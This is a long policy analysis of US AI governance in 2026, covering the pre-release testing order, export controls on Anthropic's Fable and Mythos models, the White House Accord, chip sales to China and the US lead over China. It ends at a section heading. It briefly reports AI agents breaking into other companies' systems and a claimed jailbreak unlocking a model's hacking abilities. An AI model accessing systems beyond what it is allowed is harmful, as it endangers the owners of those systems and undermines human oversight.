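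There is perhaps a 60% chance that Trump would have postponed the order even if nobody had mentioned China. He disliked regulation, and powerful companies were asking him to wait. The chance is lower than for the repeal of Biden's order or the December 2025 order on state laws, because Trump heard the argument about China and repeated it when he had to decide.

### Thirty days, by invitation

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, on 2 June, this time in private. The new version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, as the law firm Taft noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The Washington Times (2026) identified one addition, a provision to hire more cybersecurity specialists.

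The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

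The purpose is to give defenders a head start. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it before criminals use a similar model to exploit it. The order also told the Treasury to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies to set up a clearinghouse to co-ordinate the search for such flaws and the distribution of repairs. It lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the possible recipients of help.

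Trump's order differs from Biden's in almost every feature that matters to a frontier developer.

| | The 2023 order's reporting rules | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| Which models | Above a published amount of training computation, until officials set other conditions | Above a classified level of hacking ability |
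| What companies provide | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Access to the model itself |
| Legal force on companies | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | None |
| Who decides which models count | The commerce secretary | The director of the NSA |
| Power to block a release | None | None, and no authority to create a licence |

The newer scheme is more demanding in one respect, since it lets officials use a model themselves and learn things that a company's report might leave out. It also tests a model's abilities, which is a better guide to danger than measuring the computation used in training. But a company can refuse without penalty, and the scheme does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

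Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed in 2024 to give the government pre-release access to their models. The order moved the leading role to the security agencies and left the Commerce Department with a right to be consulted. It did not restore the government's legal right to see companies' own test results.

The White House was reluctant to call this oversight. It said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). The official fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), contrasts Trump's partnership with industry with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls the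 order a fundamental shift. The order changed little in law, but it showed a large change in attitude, since the president was now asking to see models before release.

Neither the order nor the fact sheet names China. The order attributes American leadership to refusing to burden companies with regulation, promises to protect their inventions from theft by adversaries, and says that better cybersecurity will strengthen "our global AI dominance". Twelve days after Trump treated staying ahead as a reason to reject testing in May, his officials presented testing as a way to do so.

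### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government's next step was compulsory. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was based on Mythos 5, a more capable model for cybersecurity work that only selected users could access. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national from using either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

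Officials worried that users could jailbreak Fable. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way to unlock Fable's full hacking abilities. These abilities reportedly included finding unknown flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them.

Anthropic gave a much less alarming account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The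 company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

The legal basis was just as unusual. The Commerce Department normally controls exports of goods, software and technical information. For years it had told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, as long as the foreigner received no code or technology. Now it treated access to a model as an export. It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

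On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, among other commitments, according to a letter described by DW. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

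Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* links this suspicion to the Pentagon's decision earlier in the year to label the company a supply-chain risk. Officials had also been stricter about Mythos than about OpenAI's similar model. But they asked a second developer to limit its release, and they dropped the controls once Anthropic made security promises, which suggests that the security concern was real. Hostility may still have affected how quickly and harshly they acted.

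The June order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, but ten days later the Commerce Department found that authority in another law. Sacks had opposed the May draft because voluntary review might turn into licensing. Within about three weeks, the government had imposed a licence requirement with no published standard and no set procedure for getting it lifted.

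Companies had good reason to prefer Biden's reporting requirement, which gave nobody the power to withdraw a product. In July Fortune quoted Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, calling Washington's policy "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Just Security warned that, without broader safety rules, the department might have to keep sending private orders to individual companies. Deregulation had removed the ordinary means of responding to a dangerous model, and officials alarmed by one used export law instead.

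### The companies ask to slow down

Anxiety grew over the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted developers to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He argued that one company could not do this alone, so democratic governments should agree on safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China.

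Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that among his rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Four months earlier, Musk had reportedly lobbied against a voluntary test.

Trump answered the next day from his golf resort in Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who predicted "things that won't happen". On 14 September, during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference, he called the concerns "a hoax" and said robots would not take over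 the world.

He therefore gave two independent reasons for refusing. If the danger is a hoax, there is no need to slow down, whatever China does. If China will seize any lead America gives up, there is a case for carrying on even if the danger is real. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made only the argument about China. He wanted "some guardrails", but also said that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security.

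The race argument is much stronger against a general slowdown than against a 30-day test. A slowdown would hold back American developers, and Amodei himself thought it required negotiations with China. Still, there is perhaps a 65% chance that Trump would have rejected a slowdown even if he had not been concerned about China, because he did not believe in the danger and disliked regulation.

Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer competitors. He told the companies they could slow down whenever they liked and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also thought they had a selfish motive, since they could face huge damages claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

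In Paris, Vance had similarly complained that regulation entrenches the leading companies, but that complaint does not fit this proposal well. A pause in frontier development would mainly restrain the companies at the front, which were the ones asking for it, and would give others time to catch up. Trump made the opposite accusation, which is hard to reconcile with Vance's. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

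Sacks's remark about permission misses Amodei's main point, which is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals and does little to reduce the overall danger. This is the race argument applied to companies instead of countries. People who oppose American restraint because of competition with China should understand why OpenAI hesitates to slow down without Google.

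By late September, the White House was almost alone in dismissing AI safety concerns. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after calling the worries a hoax, Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies for lunch and announced a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it, as did Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI. Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella had indicated agreement with Amodei.

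The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

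Trump compared the document to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules. Amodei called the document only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which was close to what he had earlier told them to do.

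The accord resembles the pledges Biden obtained from seven companies in July 2023, and four of its six signatories also signed those pledges. Biden's list was longer and explicitly covered weapons. The accord focuses more on models that break into systems unprompted, which was a prediction in 2023 and had happened by 2026. It also involves outside auditors and company boards.

It had no deadlines at first. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that a government task force adopted its charter in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. On 3 December it agreed on dates with the companies, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.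 By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check, because by New Year anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. It is much harder to tell from them whether the audits will be any good, since the auditors have no deadline for finishing and the companies write their own standards. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the controls should keep models from accessing technical systems "in unexpected ways", but it leaves each company to decide how much its auditor may see.

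### Why the administration changed course

Fear of cyberattacks best explains the June decisions. The alarm about Mythos came before the draft order, and the order deals almost entirely with hacking. The officials who pushed for action were responsible for banks and national security. If the administration had come to support AI safety in general, it would probably have included biological weapons, which its own testers were already studying. There is about a 90% chance that Trump would not have signed a testing order that June if no model had shown hacking abilities like those of Mythos.

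Public opinion was also turning against the industry. The week of the postponement, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists asked Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, 79% of Republican voters favoured such tests. In a September poll by Reuters/Ipsos, a more neutral source, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

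But in June Trump hardly acted like a president seeking votes. He signed a popular measure in private, and the White House then denied that it amounted to oversight. The electoral explanation fits the accord much better. He announced it five weeks before the midterm elections, then took reporters' questions for half an hour in front of a row of chief executives. The accord gave worried voters a visible response and required little of the companies.

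The December deadlines are harder to explain that way, because the election was over by then. Officials may still have been worried about security. The same meeting discussed weaknesses that AI companies had just found in cryptography, though the White House said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies and the White House may also have wanted to show that self-regulation works before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

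Disputes inside the administration explain its changes of direction, but not the general movement towards testing. In May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him publicly, saying the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead in testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over. The administration was so divided that a telephone call from Sacks could stop an order that many in Washington had thought was settled. But the subject came back to the president in less than two weeks, because the models that had frightened the banks still existed.

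### Rivalry was not enough

Two decisions by the Trump administration show that rivalry with China is not sufficient to cause deregulation. The administration firmly believed it was in a race with China, and its own testers had found Chinese models only months behind. Yet instead of continuing to loosen its rules, it asked for access to models before release and cut off its own citizens' access to one of the country's best models for 18 days, while Chinese developers faced no similar restraint.

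The rivalry explanation can partly account for the controls on Fable, since they kept a powerful hacking tool from foreign intelligence services. But concern about China can justify stricter control of AI as easily as looser control, so something else must decide which one a government chooses. In 2026 the choice usually depended on whether officials saw a model as a product to sell or as a weapon that someone might use against American banks.

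Rivalry with China may still have limited how far the administration went. Between May and June, it cut the review period by two-thirds, to 30 days, after Trump had complained about the lead over China. He rejected the slowdown partly for the same reason. The companies that lobbied him also wanted a shorter review or none, so their pressure could explain the cut equally well. Drafts and messages from those twelve days would help distinguish between these explanations, particularly if they showed who proposed 30 days and why.

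## Do US chip sales to China and talks with Beijing fit the rivalry explanation?

The consistency test implies that a government that drops safety rules for fear of China should also hesitate to sell China advanced chips. Yet in 2025 the Trump administration abandoned a worldwide rule on chip exports and then approved two Nvidia chips for sale to Chinese companies, the second far more powerful than the first. It tightened the controls again in November 2026. Whether this record counts against the rivalry explanation depends on what officials meant by winning.

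### Why chips matter

A developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Chinese developers have capable engineers and, in many cases, enough money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not a lack of funds.

A chip's calculating speed largely determines how fast it can train a model. When the model answers users, memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data, often limits the speed, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for every few characters of output.

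| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second (16-bit numbers) | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | Stopped April 2025, allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | Allowed under licence since the decision of December 2025 |
| B200 | About 2,250 | 8.0 | Barred |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within Biden's export limits, so it is slow at training, but it reads memory almost as fast as the H200. The H200 calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20. The H200's rated speed was also somewhat higher than that of the best Chinese chip of 2025, Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Huawei could make only in limited numbers.

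### From a worldwide rule to the H200

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip controls to the whole world. Close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced limits, and China would have remained barred. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American allies had protested the rule. The bans on selling the best chips directly to China stayed in place, so dropping the rule was a concession to customers elsewhere more than to Beijing.

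In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which stopped sales and cost the company $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. The administration reversed this decision in July, after Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, lobbied Trump in person, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the reversal to trade talks in which Washington wanted more rare earth minerals from China. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. That condition can't have been a security measure, because it didn't make the chips any less useful to Chinese developers.

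Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested in a letter to Lutnick, calling the reversal "a strategic misstep". Chinese companies bought few of the chips anyway. Lutnick had said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", which offended officials in Beijing, and they told companies not to buy the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

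On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, but not newer chips, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. The same day, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that they had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China, and argued that whoever controlled such chips would control AI. Rules published in January 2026 limited shipments of each type of chip to half the volume sold to American customers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect its share as a tariff.

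In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived in China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The first shipments under Chinese import licences followed in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

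Biden's 2023 order required owners to report any computing cluster that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, which about 100,000 H200 chips can do. Trump cancelled that requirement and, within a year, agreed to the sale of H200s to Chinese companies.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, which ended in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip sold for $25,000 to $30,000, which is a guess, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips. These sales are small for Nvidia, which sold $57 billion in total in the same quarter a year earlier, but the chips would matter a good deal to a few Chinese developers who were short of them.

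### The position in late 2026

Policy tightened abruptly in November. Huang resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at a well-known gap in the controls, which let Chinese companies rent the best chips in data centres abroad even though they could not import them.

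Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 has about 15,800 units (989 × 16), so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

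The day after the rule's release, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China, although the government hadn't withdrawn permission. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to build their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

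The timing of the new rule suggests that the scandal and pressure from Congress forced officials to act, although the rule itself looks like a response to fear of China. Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and that Trump said he understood both sides. If Trump was right about Lutnick, a member of his cabinet delayed a control on AI chips to preserve good relations with China.

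### What counts as winning

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, answered the charge of inconsistency by judging the race by market share. He thought America would win if most of the world used its chips and models. On this view, a ban on sales gives Huawei a captive market in China, and the money and experience it gains there help it improve its chips and eventually sell them everywhere, while selling slightly older American chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and pays for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Huang made a similar case, calling it "a disservice to our country" to give up the Chinese market.

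Even Phenomenal World, which is hostile to the administration, agrees that Biden's controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But Chinese officials discouraged purchases of American chips and promoted domestic ones even when Washington was willing to sell, so their drive for self-sufficiency doesn't seem to depend much on American export policy. Sacks's definition also covers models. A Chinese company can use H200s to train a model that anyone can download for free and that competes with American models in the markets Sacks wants to win.

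People who think the country with the most computing power will win reach the opposite conclusion. They think every good chip sold to China reduces the American lead, whether a Chinese company owns it or rents it in Malaysia. David Feith of the Hudson Institute and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both hold versions of this view, and most of Washington seemed to share it in early 2025. According to Phenomenal World, no major technology company dared to propose selling China the leading chips when the White House asked for advice that March. The case for selling gained ground only after the H20 ban had begun to cost Nvidia billions, which is some evidence against the idea that the sales followed from a theory of how to win.

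Neither definition of winning gives much reason to drop safety tests. If winning means gaining customers, foreign buyers have to trust American models, and evidence that Chinese models are easier to hijack helps American companies sell theirs. Tests would hurt sales only if they delayed products long enough for buyers to go elsewhere. If winning means having more computing power, tests don't change the number of chips, and Biden's requirement that companies report how they protected their model weights from theft arguably helped preserve the American lead.

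A third definition of winning is being the first country to reach some decisive level of AI and so gaining a permanent advantage. Under this definition, tests could conflict with winning because a delay of weeks might matter. Trump came close to this definition in September 2026 when he said that "whoever wins AI wins".

| What winning means | Policy on chips for China | Policy on safety tests |
|---|---|---|
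| Most of the world uses American technology | Sell all but the best | Keep them, if they are quick |
| The most computing power | Withhold, and restrict rentals abroad | Keep them, especially checks on security |
| Reaching a decisive breakthrough first | Withhold anything useful for training | Possibly drop those that cause delay |

The definition that might justify dropping the tests is therefore also the one that most clearly rules out selling the H200. It is hard for an official to hold consistently both that the race is too close for a 30-day test and that it is safe to sell China nearly 100,000 good chips in three months.

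### Talks with Beijing

Biden had restricted chip sales to China while seeking talks with Beijing on the dangers of AI. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This showed that the two rivals could agree on a limit that neither thought would make it lose the race, though the understanding was not a treaty and had no means of verification.

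Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the September meeting, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It promised another exchange by November, according to its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

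In China's account of the talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse of AI. "We didn't spend that much time talking about it," Trump said afterwards (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He said he "would rather not integrate" because the United States was far ahead: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

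Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, which goes a little further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

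Xi's offers do not prove that he would accept real limits. China gives up little by talking, and because it is behind, it might gain from anything that slowed the United States. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese academic quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Xi simply aimed "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) found that each country saw the other as the obstacle.

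### Willing to trade, reluctant to restrain

Opponents of safety rules usually object that China would not follow them. An official who regretted giving up a useful rule for that reason should at least want to find out whether China would accept it too. Trump's officials explored this for incidents and military decisions, so they did not refuse all co-operation. But Trump rejected the idea for the development of frontier models, where his officials relied on the argument most, without finding out whether China would agree.

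He may have had sound reasons. An agreement to limit training would be hard to verify, and a country that is behind can use a pause to copy the leader's methods. He also seems to have understood co-operation as sharing technology, which a safety agreement need not involve. But if the worry was about giving China access to American technology, selling H200s gave it more access than comparing safety tests would have.

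Disbelief in the danger explains his position more simply. A president who thinks the warnings are a hoax has no reason to negotiate with China about them, and if he also likes trade deals, he will sell it chips. Fear of China is not needed to explain either choice, though pride in being ahead clearly influenced how he talked about both.

The approval of the H200 is perhaps three times as likely if officials put commercial and diplomatic aims first as it is if they mainly wanted to hold back Chinese AI. It is much weaker evidence about the motives of officials who sincerely accepted Sacks's definition, since they would have approved the sales out of rivalry, as some probably did. Their version of the rivalry explanation is consistent with the sales, but it gives them little reason to oppose testing.

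The divisions inside the administration support the same conclusion. Sacks, who led the camp that favoured selling chips, also warned Trump against the testing order in May 2026. A general dislike of restrictions on American technology companies can explain both positions. Bessent called in the banks over Anthropic's Mythos model that spring and pressed for tighter chip controls in the autumn. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export bureau, announced that his Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Bessent worried more openly than Sacks about "dangerous" Chinese models, and he sided with those who wanted more control over chips and more attention to what American models could do.

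## Would safety rules have cost the United States its lead over China?

The race argument could be sound even if officials only used it as an excuse, so it needs a test of its own. It depends on four premises:

1. Being ahead in frontier AI matters greatly, because the leading country gains military and economic advantages that a follower cannot easily win back.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to shrink that lead.
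3. China would not slow its own developers to the same degree.
4. The time saved by dropping the rules is worth more than the protection they gave.

Someone can reasonably believe that AI is very dangerous and still fear that American rules would leave the most dangerous models to a less careful government. But the argument holds against a particular rule only if all four of its premises are true of that rule. A person who was 70% sure of each premise, and considered them independent, should be only 24% sure that all four are true (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

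Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks the argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He denies that a lead lasts, that rules must slow developers much, and that being first makes a country safer. He is right about most of the rules the United States dropped, but some of his evidence is weaker than he thinks. Heavier rules could also have set the country back considerably.

### How far ahead the United States is

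By one broad measure, the United States led China by about three months at the end of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. It found the date when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the best model whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had 368 points by then.

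The figure depends on the date of measurement. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, dates the model's launch to 24 October, which would make the gap 53 days. Raschka notes that American companies may also have reached the same score earlier with private models. He compares open models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of China with the United States. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

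The gap is wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured it with an index of cybersecurity tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The best open model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4, released in March with a score of 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April with a score of 162. That puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

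The British AISI got a similar result in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the earlier GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

| Source | What it compares | Chinese or open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
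| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| British AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST, May 2026 | Overall ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Similarly, Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI, the American testing center, found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself. The three-month estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

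All these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from a forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to match today's best model. The two measures differ when progress speeds up. Two American models made an unusually large jump in hacking in April 2026, and by late October the Chinese model GLM-5.3 still scored slightly below both. The forward-looking gap in hacking was therefore more than six months, though nobody could yet say how much more.

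### Training on American answers

US officials say the gap would be wider if Chinese companies had not copied US models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Reuters later quoted an unnamed official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

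There is little evidence about which Chinese models were distilled from American ones. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not comment. The Decoder linked the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to suspected distillation as well. That is plausible because American models refuse many requests about hacking, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about ordinary programming. But companies can also deliberately hold back a model's hacking ability, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily.

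Moonshot credits K3's progress to its own engineering, including a new training method and a new way for the model to handle long texts. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This would be a good reply if the defences worked, but outsiders don't know whether they did, and Moonshot could have trained on answers it collected earlier. Distillation probably helped Chinese developers, but nobody has publicly measured how much.

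American safety rules did not cause the United States to lose ground in either account. If Chinese companies caught up mainly by copying, the United States was losing its lead because its companies sold access to their models. The remedy is to check who the customers are and watch for suspicious use, which are also safety measures. Releasing models sooner would only let Chinese companies start copying earlier. If Chinese engineers did most of the work themselves, American rules were still not to blame, since hardly any were in force.

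### What a lead of a few months is worth

Abiri thinks a short lead is a poor reason to give up lasting protection. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which tracked the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The American advantage fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and, in 2024, almost twelve times as much private investment. He attributes the narrowing gap to falling costs, open publication and researchers who carry their knowledge between employers.

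China was still months behind the United States at the end of 2026, although that trend, if extended, would have put it ahead during 2025. The American lead has lasted in the sense that a follower that is always three months behind never has the best model. Abiri's evidence supports the narrower claim that any particular ability spreads within months. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because Washington cannot keep them to itself for long.

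Supporters of racing argue that a short lead makes every week matter. Their best argument is that advantages may compound. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the country with more chips can run more of these systems, and a lead of months could grow quickly. The United States has its largest lead in chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But requiring companies to report safety tests would not reduce the number of chips the United States has.

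There is also a safety argument for racing. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by slowing down to make very powerful systems safe. With a rival close behind, he argued, a country could not slow down without risking being overtaken. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the plan assumes a government that wants to use its lead this way, and they see little sign of one in Washington. Trump's refusal of a slowdown in September 2026 supports that assessment. They also doubt that China would do nothing while the United States built superintelligence, and note that an American monopoly could serve a dictator at home.

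Even so, Aschenbrenner was right that a lead can provide time for safety work. The British AISI treats the gap in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards. On this view, a month of testing is one of the intended uses of the lead.

### What the rules would have cost in time

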